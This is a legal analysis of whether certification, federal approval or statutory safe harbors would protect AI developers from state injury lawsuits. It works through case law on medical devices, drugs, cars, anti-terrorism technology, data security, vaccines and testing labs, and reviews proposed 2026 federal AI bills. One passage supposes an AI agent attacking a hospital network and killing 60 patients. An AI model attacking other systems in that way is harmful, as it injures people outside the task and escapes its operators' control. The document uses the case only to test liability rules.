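In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law implicitly bars state-law claims for defrauding the FDA. Surgeons had used bone screws in patients' spines, and the patients said that a consultant had helped the manufacturer obtain clearance by telling the FDA that the screws were for arm and leg bones. The Court reasoned that the agency has its own powers to punish fraud, and it worried that the threat of lawsuits would lead applicants to submit large numbers of documents that the agency neither wanted nor needed.

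Together, the two cases allow only a narrow set of claims. The patient must show that the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, or *Riegel* bars the claim. The claim must also rest on a duty that state law imposes independently, or *Buckman* bars it.

Federal approval is least likely to bar lawsuits over manufacturing defects, since state law already makes companies liable for products that depart from their intended design. In *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010), a federal appeals court let a woman sue over a hip implant that had to be replaced. Shortly before she received the implant, the FDA had told the manufacturer that its production methods broke federal rules. The court also recognized that patients often cannot describe the violation in detail at the start of a case, because the FDA's approval files are largely confidential.

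Claims that a manufacturer failed to report injuries to the FDA depend more on state law. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), Richard Stengel became paralyzed after using a pump that delivered pain medicine to his spine. He said Medtronic had failed to report similar injuries to the FDA. A federal appeals court allowed the claim because it understood Arizona law to require such reports. In *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), Arizona's supreme court held that state law imposed no such duty, so federal law barred the claim.

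Suppose the FDA had fully approved version 4.0 of the pharmacy assistant and required its permission for any change to how the assistant answers dosing questions. If the developer then made such a change in version 4.1 without permission, the patient would have a good parallel claim, because the developer would have broken a federal requirement and ordinary negligence law also requires care in changing a product. The patient would still have to prove that the unapproved change caused the wrong dose, so the claim would probably fail if version 4.0 had given the same dangerous answer.

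### Drugs: approval without a preemption clause

The FDA also reviews new drugs at length, but the law on prescription drugs has no clause expressly overriding state requirements, as the law on medical devices does. The Supreme Court relied partly on that difference in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), when it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not bar a state-law claim that the label's warnings were inadequate.

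Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A staff member injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method called IV push. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell clinicians to avoid the method. A jury found the warning inadequate and set her damages at $7.4 million.

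The Supreme Court rejected, 6 to 3, Wyeth's argument that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. An FDA regulation lets a drugmaker strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court also saw no sign that Congress considered injury lawsuits an obstacle to drug regulation, since Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but had never written one for prescription drugs. The Court added that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially after sales begin, and that lawsuits can uncover hazards the agency has missed.

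Wyeth could have won with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning. The Court explained this test in *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people had sued Merck, saying it failed to warn them that its bone drug Fosamax could cause unusual thigh fractures. Merck had proposed a warning about stress fractures, and the FDA had rejected it. The Court held that a drugmaker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides this question. Only actions the FDA takes under authority from Congress can count.

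Generic drug makers cannot change their warnings on their own, because federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version. The Supreme Court so held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) and barred claims that generic makers should have strengthened their warnings. As a result, patients injured by a drug could sue over its label only if they had taken the brand-name version.

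### Cars: minimum standards and deliberate choices

The federal government sets safety standards for cars but does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards. The federal law on vehicle safety bars state standards that differ from federal ones on the same subject, but its saving clause preserves some state law. Under that clause, complying with a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, the law that judges have developed case by case.

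Even so, Honda won *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag. The federal standard required automatic protection, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in only some 1987 cars. The Department of Transportation had chosen to phase in the requirement and allow a mix of devices, partly because it feared a public backlash against airbags. The Court held, 5 to 4, that a state-law duty to install airbags in all similar cars would have obstructed that plan. It ruled that the saving clause protected injury claims from the express preemption clause but not from an actual conflict with federal policy.

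*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) narrowed that holding. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. Relatives who had lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let manufacturers install either kind in that seat. The Court allowed the lawsuit, with no Justice dissenting. The department had left manufacturers a choice because it thought shoulder belts there would cost too much for the benefit, not because it wanted a mix of belts. The Court reasoned that if such a judgment were enough to bar a lawsuit, every federal minimum would also become a maximum.

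In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife had died after falling from a boat and being struck by its propeller argued that the engine should have had a propeller guard. The federal boating law says a state may not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" on boat safety that differs from the federal rules. The Supreme Court unanimously read "a law or regulation" to mean statutes and regulations, not the common-law duties that juries apply. It also held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require guards did not stop a state from imposing liability for leaving them out.

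### How far a private AI certificate meets these conditions

Premarket approval of medical devices displaced so much of state injury law because four conditions were all met. A federal agency made the decision, the decision set requirements for the specific product, the review was thorough, and Congress had written a clause barring additional state requirements.

A certificate from a private body fails the first condition because the Constitution gives priority to federal law, and a certifier's opinion is not federal law. Government licensing of the certifier would not change this by itself. In *Riegel*, the FDA approved the catheter, whereas a licensing agency would approve only the organization that examined the AI system. Developers could argue that the certifier was applying a federal standard, but a court would probably bar lawsuits on that basis only if Congress had given the certifier's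 verdict that effect.

The second condition is also a poor fit. Medtronic could not alter its catheter without permission, so it was harsh to hold the company liable for failing to do so. A certified developer can normally improve its system without permission. The pharmacy assistant's certificate did not stop the developer from adding a check against the prescription on file. The developer is more like Wyeth, which was free to strengthen its warning. A certificate that required the certifier's consent before any change would bring the developer closer to Medtronic's position, but a private contract cannot override the patient's rights under state law.

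AI evaluators may come closest to matching federal device approval in the depth of their review. Apollo Research's project inside OpenAI involved six people for four months. If they worked full time, they spent about 3,800 hours, more than three times the average that the Court cited for a full device approval. But Apollo was looking for particular dangers and did not decide whether the benefits of a whole product outweighed its risks. A certifier that asked the pharmacy assistant 3,000 questions might finish in far less time. The comparison in hours is also crude, because the FDA's average covers its staff's review of an application but not the clinical trials the manufacturer had already run.

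No federal law yet has a preemption clause for certified AI systems, so the fourth condition is not met either. Congress could meet this condition more easily than the others, because the Constitution does not require 1,200 hours of review, or any review, before a federal statute can override state law. The RISE Act would override claims against some developers in return for published documents, without anyone testing the product. The stronger argument for the other conditions is about policy. The patient in *Riegel* lost the claim, but an expert agency had at least evaluated the product that caused the injury.

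The car cases leave developers another possible argument, based on implied preemption. Suppose a federal agency deliberately told developers to try several methods of preventing dangerous medical answers so that it could compare them. A verdict that required one of those methods might obstruct federal policy, as in *Geier*. If the agency merely set a minimum test and let developers choose how to pass it, the case would be closer to *Williamson*, and an injured patient could still sue.

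### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law or regulation "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft's definition of development covers training, fine-tuning and the developer's decision, before release, on whether a model meets safety thresholds.

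Injury claims would almost certainly have survived. The draft preserved state laws of general applicability, common-law remedies, and state rules on what happens once a model is in use. Some states govern product liability by statute, so a claim there might not count as a common-law remedy, but those statutes apply to products generally and would have fallen under the exception for laws of general applicability. Even without these exceptions, the claims would probably have survived, because the main clause used nearly the same words as the boating law in *Sprietsma*, which did not bar common-law claims.

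The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* likewise said that the draft would preserve common-law remedies, "including product liability claims." Trahan's office alone prepared the document, so a judge would give it little weight beside the draft's text, but here the text supports it.

The pharmacy's patient could therefore have sued for both negligence and defective design. Cases under state liability rules written only for AI, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, would have been harder. A developer could have argued that strict liability for AI models specifically regulates their development, because it influences decisions about training and testing. The state would have answered that it was regulating harm after release. The draft did not settle this, although the state's reading fits its wording better.

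Most of the criticism of the draft concerned state safety laws rather than lawsuits. Critics said it would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state AI laws.

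### The FRONTIER Act, as introduced and as revised

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower version as a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a July 23 referral to committee.

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only for disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The pharmacy patient's claim does not involve a risk of that size, so section 9 would not affect it.

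The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The bill would therefore replace Illinois's audit requirement with a federal one. California's SB 813, which became law later, would be more likely to survive because it does not require developers to do anything. But a developer could argue, as the Business Software Alliance has, that the law's evidence rule makes audits compulsory in practice.

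Section 9 is less favorable to victims of a catastrophe than the June draft. It covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement," and in *Riegel* the Court said that a reference to state requirements normally includes common-law duties. Section 9 also drops the June draft's express protection for common-law remedies. But the bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence and product liability law fits that description.

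Suppose an AI agent attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die. Their families could make three different arguments:

- The developer should have built the agent so that it could not attack other systems. This concerns design, which is not among the three subjects, so section 9 would not bar it.
- The developer should have told hospitals what its tests had found. This comes close to the disclosure rules, and the developer could argue that a verdict would create a new obligation to disclose.
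- The developer should have hired an outside auditor when its competitors did. This is the *T.J. Hooper* argument about skipped certification, and it falls squarely within the subject of audits.

The families would probably win on the second and third arguments too, because negligence law is old and applies to everyone. But they would have to litigate the point, and the developer could tell the court that Congress had considered protecting common-law remedies by name and then left that language out. Adding a sentence to the bill that expressly protects those remedies would prevent the dispute.

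The bill does not create anything like premarket approval either. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could not treat the lack of a suspension as permission, for much the same reason that the Coast Guard's inaction did not help the engine maker in *Sprietsma*. In the rare case where a suspension order required a particular safeguard and a plaintiff claimed that the safeguard itself was the defect, the developer could argue that it was impossible to obey both the order and the duty claimed in the lawsuit.

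The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the kind of judgment the Court trusted the FDA to make in *Riegel*. But the IVO would be a private organization, and it would rely largely on examining the developer's framework and practices. The bill shields IVOs from lawsuits but gives developers no such protection in return.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. Neither, they say, does Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If the three proposals stay that way, a developer would have to rely on implied preemption to defeat an injury claim.

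The MONITOR Act would give developers the strongest argument that federal approval bars lawsuits, because the government would have to approve each advanced model before its release, though IVOs would be involved in the evaluation. Without a preemption clause, however, an approved model would be in roughly the same legal position as an approved drug. If the developer could still add safeguards after approval, *Levine* suggests that injured people could sue it for not adding them. The developer would have a good defense if it had told the regulator everything relevant and proposed the safeguard in dispute, and the regulator had refused it.

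Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach to new models. The administration's informal agreement to a release is unlikely to preempt state-law claims against the developer, because under *Albrecht* an agency's decision displaces state law only if Congress gave the agency authority to make it.

The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to the conditions in *Riegel* in one respect, since government evaluators would test models against government safety standards. But Hashim and colleagues report that it would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its drafters evidently think thorough federal review and liability can coexist, which is closer to how the law treats brand-name drugs than to how it treats fully approved medical devices.

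## How have safe harbors for certified or compliant companies worked in other fields?

Preemption protects companies mostly as a by-product of federal regulation. Other American laws offer protection more openly, either to reward companies for meeting a standard or to keep useful products on the market. Examples include the SAFETY Act of 2002 for anti-terrorism technology (unrelated to the SAFE AI Act), several state laws for data security, and a federal program for childhood vaccines. Only the vaccine program has a long record of deciding injury claims. No court appears to have ruled on the SAFETY Act's main protections, and there are few if any rulings on the data-security laws.

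### The government contractor defense

The SAFETY Act's strongest protection comes from a lawsuit over a 1983 Marine Corps helicopter crash. The helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

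In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that choosing military equipment means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that federal law already protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. It expected that contractors would raise their prices or refuse the work if they were liable instead. The Court added the third condition because a contractor could otherwise gain by keeping quiet about a danger. No statute created this defense, and Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had lobbied Congress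 for such a statute without success.

The pharmacy assistant's developer could not use the *Boyle* defense because it designed the assistant for a private customer and no government official approved the specifications.

### The SAFETY Act: an insurance cap and a presumed defense

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to encourage companies to sell security products despite the risk of enormous lawsuits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides which products and services qualify for the act's liability protection. According to Smart (2019), in *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting*, DHS considers whether the seller faces an extremely large or unquantifiable risk of liability and whether the technology would probably stay off the market without protection. DHS also considers how useful and effective the technology is.

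The first level of protection is designation. Under the U.S. Code's *Litigation management* provisions, a designated seller must carry liability insurance in an amount DHS sets, and its total liability for one attack cannot exceed that amount. Victims cannot recover punitive damages. They can recover for pain and suffering only if they were physically hurt, and only in proportion to the seller's share of responsibility. The court also subtracts from their award whatever they receive from other sources because of the attack.

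DHS bases the insurance requirement on how much coverage the market can supply without unreasonably distorting the product's price, so the required amount can fall far short of the harm an attack causes.

The second level, certification, adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. Before certifying a product, DHS reviews whether the design will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A victim can then overcome the presumption only with evidence that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in submitting information to DHS. This protection goes well beyond *Boyle*, covering sales to private customers and products the government didn't order. A contractor that carelessly failed to mention a known danger would lose the *Boyle* defense, but a certified seller that made the same mistake would apparently keep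 its protection.

DHS says it may also terminate the approval of a seller that fails to certify that it has kept up its insurance, and that a seller may lose protection if it significantly changes the technology without telling the department. Routine changes within the scope of the approval need no notice. Above all, the act limits liability only for harm connected with an event that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be an act of terrorism.

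Companies were slow to sign up for protection under the SAFETY Act. In a 2008 article, the Federal Bar Association called the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) record with the act "uneven at best" and described the application as lengthy. Interest has since grown. Law firm lawyers Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson (2026) write in *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* that DHS has approved thousands of products and services, for terms of five to eight years. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists crash barriers, explosives scanners and airport security plans, among others. DHS has also approved standards, including the National Basketball Association's security rules for arenas.

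One entry on the list, approved in September 2026, is Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner that its maker has promoted as using AI. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of exaggerating how well its scanners detected weapons. The FTC's complaint cited a school where a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed a classmate. The company settled. A lawsuit over such a stabbing would proceed under ordinary state law, because the act would apply only if there were a finding of terrorism.

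### The Las Vegas shooting

No one had litigated the act before a gunman opened fire on a Las Vegas concert on October 1, 2017, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. He fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel, where he had brought in 21 suitcases of weapons over about six days. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert grounds. Victims accused the company of failing to monitor the gunman and train its staff.

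MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation to provide security at the concert. According to Claims Journal (2018), DHS had certified some of the company's services less than six months earlier. In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,900 victims and relatives, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. It argued that the shooting was an act of terrorism, that the SAFETY Act allowed claims only against the seller of the certified service, and that MGM was only a buyer.

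If MGM was right, the victims might not have recovered damages from anyone. The act would have barred claims against the hotel, and the security company could have raised its presumed defense.

The theory had two serious weaknesses. First, many of the claims concerned what happened inside the hotel, which had little to do with security at the concert. According to PSPA's *Safety Act Designation*, which summarizes the department's reading of the act, only the seller can be sued over a technology's failure, but users remain responsible for their own negligence. Second, the Secretary had not found that the shooting was terrorism. Dismas Locaria, a lawyer who specializes in the act, said in The Nevada Independent that MGM's attempt to have a judge decide whether it was terrorism "probably runs afoul of the statute and regulations."

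No court resolved either point. In September 2018, according to the Associated Press (2018), Judge Richard Boulware was still asking for proof of the contractor's certification and insurance before deciding whether the cases belonged in federal court. The parties settled in October 2019, before discovery, MGM's lawyers report (Munger, Tolles & Olson, *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*). A state judge approved the $800 million settlement in September 2020. Insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million without admitting liability, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020).

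The settlement averaged about $182,000 for each of roughly 4,400 claimants. If the only money available had been a security contractor's insurance of, say, $100 million, the average would have been about $23,000. The act may have helped MGM negotiate, but the settlement doesn't show how much.

### State data-security laws: a defense without a certifier

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defense in data breach lawsuits if they have a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the ISO 27000 standards. Companies in regulated fields such as health care can rely on the federal security rules for their industry. The requirements depend on the company's size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

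No outside body has to approve the program. The company decides for itself whether it conforms, and after a breach it must prove that to a court. The defense has clear limits:

- It covers tort claims, such as negligence, that the company's poor security caused the breach. Customers can still sue for breach of contract.
- It applies to lawsuits under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so a national company could still face claims elsewhere.
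- When a framework changes, the company has one year to catch up.

Other states offer different protections. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021, but a company loses it if it knew of a threat and failed to act within a reasonable time, and that threat led to the breach. Connecticut barred only punitive damages in 2021, and Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee's 2024 law protects companies from class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless they were grossly negligent or worse, and it doesn't require them to follow a framework. Florida's legislature passed a broad immunity in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

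There are no reliable figures on how many companies have adopted security programs because of these laws. Ohio keeps no register, since a company needs to claim the defense only after someone sues it. No published decision appears to have granted Ohio's defense, or rejected it after examining a company's security program.

This silence is understandable because many data-breach cases end early, when the people whose data leaked cannot show that anyone misused it, and many others settle as class actions. The defense is also hard to use at the start of a case, when a judge mostly takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. To prove that its program conformed to a framework, a company has to open its security records to the other side, which may find the unpatched server or ignored warning that caused the breach.

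If a law rewarded an AI developer for following NIST's AI risk framework, the developer would have similar trouble proving that it had done so. It would be easier to prove that it held a certificate from an outside body, which partly explains why Ohio's AI bill relies on one.

### Childhood vaccines: a fund in place of most lawsuits

In the late 1970s and 1980s, growing numbers of parents sued vaccine makers, many over a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), some manufacturers left the market and the rest raised their prices. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that sends injury claims first to a federal program, which is funded by an excise tax on each dose.

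The program covers vaccines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women, once Congress has taxed them and the Secretary of Health and Human Services has added them to an official table. Manufacturers do not apply for legal protection.

An injured person files a petition against the government, and a special master, a kind of specialist judge, decides it. The petitioner does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on the program's injury table and began within the listed time after vaccination, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, the petitioner must prove causation. The program usually pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails.

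A petitioner dissatisfied with the program's decision can reject it and sue the manufacturer, but the 1986 law leaves few grounds for a suit. Hannah Bruesewitz had a series of seizures after receiving the vaccine as an infant in 1992 and was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents lost their claim in the program and then sued, arguing that the manufacturer should have sold a safer version. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 that the law bars all design-defect claims against vaccine makers.

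Federal vaccine law protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a vaccine with proper preparation and warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court majority, concluded that this bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. He reasoned that if a better design could make a side effect avoidable, hardly any side effect would count as unavoidable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, replied that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced. The majority thought that federal agencies and the compensation program did enough.

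Injured people can still sue over manufacturing defects and inadequate warnings. Courts presume that a manufacturer's warnings were adequate if it followed the FDA's rules on them. The manufacturer loses that presumption if it defrauded the agency or wrongfully withheld information, or if the injured person proves by clear and convincing evidence that it was careless.

Unlike the other two schemes, the vaccine program has decided many claims. It had decided 26,670 petitions and compensated 13,310 by August 1, 2026, at a total cost of about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the agency that runs it. About 60 percent of compensation came through settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine had caused the injury. A decision takes two to three years on average. The program pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death, a limit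 that Congress has not raised since the 1980s.

A second program has a compensation fund but has paid very little. In 2005 Congress gave makers of emergency treatments and vaccines broader immunity and set up a separate compensation program, which has covered COVID-19 vaccines. Government staff decide the claims without a judge, claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the program does not pay lawyers. By June 2026 it had found only 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible for compensation, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Some claims failed because they were weak or incomplete, but the program also requires stronger proof than the childhood program does.

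Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has called the childhood program corrupt, without evidence, and wants it to cover more injuries. KFF reports that his allies have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions to the table, and that others fear this could make the fund insolvent. The law requires expert review and public comment before he can change the table.

### What an AI scheme could copy

| | SAFETY Act | Ohio's data-security law | Childhood vaccine program |
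|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | DHS, for each technology | NIST and other framework writers, or federal regulators | Federal health agencies, which license and recommend vaccines |
| Who checks compliance | DHS, before an attack | The company, and a court after a breach | Federal health agencies |
| What victims can still recover | Up to the insurance limit after designation, possibly nothing from a certified seller | Nothing in tort if the defense succeeds | Compensation from the fund, plus a few kinds of lawsuit |
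| Record | Thousands of approvals, no ruling on the main protections | No uptake figures, few if any rulings | 26,670 petitions decided |

The insurance requirement would be the easiest feature to add to an AI bill. Ohio's HB 628, which would presume verified systems free of liability, does not require insurance for that presumption. Suppose a law capped the pharmacy developer's total liability at $10 million and required it to carry that much insurance. A single patient with a $4 million loss would recover in full. But if one faulty update injured 50 patients that badly, their losses would total $200 million and they would recover only 5% of them. A cap therefore suits AI systems that injure people one at a time better than systems that can injure many people through the same mistake.

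Two rules on when a company loses protection would also transfer well. The SAFETY Act's notice rule would require the developer to report version 4.1 if the update was significant. HB 628 has a similar reporting duty, but the patient must prove that the developer's failure to report caused the injury. A stricter law could end the protection as soon as the developer released an unreported change. Utah's rule about known threats would help the patient if pharmacists had complained about confused doses and the developer had done nothing.

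The vaccine injury table would be harder to copy for AI because it matches a known product with known injuries, and general-purpose AI can cause harm in too many ways to list. A table might work for a narrow use, such as medication advice. It could create a presumption of causation when an app's logs show that it recommended more than the prescribed dose and the patient is hospitalized for an overdose of that drug within two weeks.

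A fee on each use could fund awards, as the vaccine tax does, but only if injuries were rare. From 2006 to 2024, the vaccine program compensated about two petitions for every million doses distributed. At the fiscal year 2025 average of roughly $138,000 per award, that rate would cost about 27 cents a dose. If the pharmacy assistant injured two patients per million dosing questions and each award was $4 million, the fee would have to be $8 a question.

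Protection under the SAFETY Act also depends partly on whether a technology would reach the market without it, and Congress created the vaccine program after manufacturers had begun to leave the market. An AI law could require similar evidence of need. Developers of general-purpose assistants would struggle to provide it, since they already sell their products without a safe harbor. The maker of a specialized medical tool that no insurer will cover at an affordable price would have a better case.

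## Can a person injured by a certified product sue the certifier?

In many states an injured person can sue the certifier, but the claim is narrower than one against the manufacturer. The person must usually have a physical injury and prove that the certifier undertook to check for the hazard that caused it and did so carelessly. The claim matters most when the manufacturer cannot pay, or when a law like Ohio's HB 628 would protect the manufacturer. Legislators could also protect the certifier, as the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs. Without such a law, a court would start from a small group of cases about testing laboratories, magazine seals and industry standards.

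### A fire extinguisher and a pair of shoes

On January 27, 1963, Allen Hempstead was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked when an extinguisher a co-worker was using exploded and injured him. The extinguisher's label read "Tested 500 pounds" and included the name of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) with the word "Inspected." The manufacturer had hired UL, a testing organization that publishes lists of products that meet its standards and lets their manufacturers attach its label.

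Hempstead sued both companies. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware considered whether he could sue UL. UL pointed out that it had not made or sold the extinguisher and had no contract with him. Courts had once rejected most injury claims by people who had no contract with the defendant. By the 1960s they had largely abandoned that rule for manufacturers, but Judge Steel found no decision about a testing company. He predicted that Virginia's courts would hold UL responsible for a careless approval under the principle of negligent undertaking, and he refused to dismiss the claim before trial.

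UL also argued that it only checked products against its standards and did not approve their designs. The judge called this "straining at words," since listing a product tacitly approves its design. He noted that the county's fire code required apartment buildings to have suitable extinguishers and let the official who chose them rely on UL's listings. UL's approval had therefore helped the manufacturer sell to the building where Hempstead worked. At that stage the judge only assumed that UL had been careless, so UL could still argue at trial that the extinguisher exploded because the manufacturer had joined its metal parts badly, not because of the design.

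In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman sued Hearst, the publisher of Good Housekeeping, over a pair of shoes that carried the magazine's seal. She bought the shoes in March 1966, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. She said the soles were too slippery for such floors. Hearst let its advertisers use the seal, and the magazine told readers, "We satisfy ourselves that products advertised in Good Housekeeping are good ones." The woman said she had bought the shoes because of the seal, and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all.

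A trial judge dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the California Court of Appeal revived the one for negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement. The court reasoned that Hearst owed buyers ordinary care in issuing its seal because it had lent its reputation to sell the shoes for its own profit. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court disagreed, holding that someone who claims to be a disinterested examiner with special knowledge, as Hearst had, can be liable for careless opinions as well as careless statements of fact.

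But the court refused to let her sue Hearst in strict liability, which would not have required proof of carelessness. At most, Hearst had implied that it had examined samples. Strict liability would have made Hearst pay even if the design was sound and a factory mistake had made one pair defective. The court thought only businesses that make or supply products should bear that risk.

This reasoning fits software less well, because every copy of version 4.1 of the pharmacy assistant is identical. A certifier that tested version 4.1 tested the same software the patient used, even though its answers can vary. A court would still probably refuse to hold the certifier strictly liable, because the certifier neither makes nor supplies the assistant, so the patient would have to prove that the certifier was careless.

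Later California cases limited *Hanberry*. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal rejected a claim against a magazine that had carried an advertisement for the product but had not endorsed it. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a shopper claimed that chicken had been falsely certified as humanely raised. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, she could not use *Hanberry* because the chicken had not physically harmed her. The rules for careless statements that cause only financial loss protect far fewer people. They matter more for auditors and ship inspectors than for the pharmacy's patient, who was hospitalized.

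### What the injured person must prove

The principle Judge Steel applied in *Hempstead* comes from section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It covers anyone who undertakes a paid or unpaid service for someone else and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person. A certifier usually provides the service to the manufacturer that hired it, and the third person is the user.

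The injured person must first show that the certifier took on the particular task it is accused of doing badly. In California, a judge decides whether the certifier undertook a task and how far that undertaking extended, so a certifier can win on this point without a jury trial.

The injured person must then show that the certifier failed to use reasonable care in doing the task. This is the ordinary negligence test, so a certifier does not guarantee that the product is safe. If the pharmacy's certifier asked 3,000 well-chosen dosing questions, scored the answers by a sound method and missed a rare fault, it would not be liable. It might be liable if its staff skipped a third of the questions to meet a deadline.

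Finally, the failure must have caused physical harm, and there must be at least one of three links between the certifier's work and that harm:

1. The certifier's carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
2. The certifier had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person.
3. The harm resulted because the client or the injured person relied on the certifier's work.

**Increased risk** depends on what the court compares. The judge in *Hempstead* compared a careless approval with a careful one, and by that comparison almost any careless test increases the risk. Other courts ask whether the injured person would have been safer if the defendant had done nothing. A certifier can then argue that the product was just as dangerous before it was certified. The plaintiff in *Hempstead* might have met even this stricter test, because the fire official could rely on UL's listing when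 deciding which extinguishers the building could use. To meet it, the pharmacy's patient would need evidence that the chain would not have launched the assistant without the certificate.

**A duty taken over** is easiest to see in *Sheridan v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.*, which Washington's supreme court decided in 1940, before section 324A existed. In a Seattle building, a freight elevator's doors failed to close after the car left, and a man stepped into the empty shaft. The building owner's insurer had agreed to inspect the elevator and file reports with the city, which banned the use of elevators without regular inspections. The court held the insurer liable for its careless inspections. A certifier that only adds its tests to the manufacturer's own is a harder case, because courts have differed on whether a defendant must take over the whole duty or only part of it. The patient would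 have a better argument if the pharmacy's developer had stopped testing doses itself because the certifier did so.

**Reliance** by either the manufacturer or the injured person can count. A patient who had never heard of the certifier could still establish reliance if the developer released version 4.1 because the certifier had passed it.

A certifier can also be careless after it issues the mark. *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994) concerned an association that published a plumbing code and listed the products that met it. Building inspectors would not accept products without its mark. The association listed a plastic pipe, then learned that the pipe might not meet the code, and tests proved that it did not. About a month later, builders installed the pipe in a Sacramento apartment complex, where it deteriorated early and caused extensive property damage. The association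 kept the pipe on its list for eight months after the tests, and finally removed it because the manufacturer had not paid its inspection fees. The California Court of Appeal held that the association had undertaken to remove from its list pipe makers that would not meet its standards, and that consumers needed this protection.

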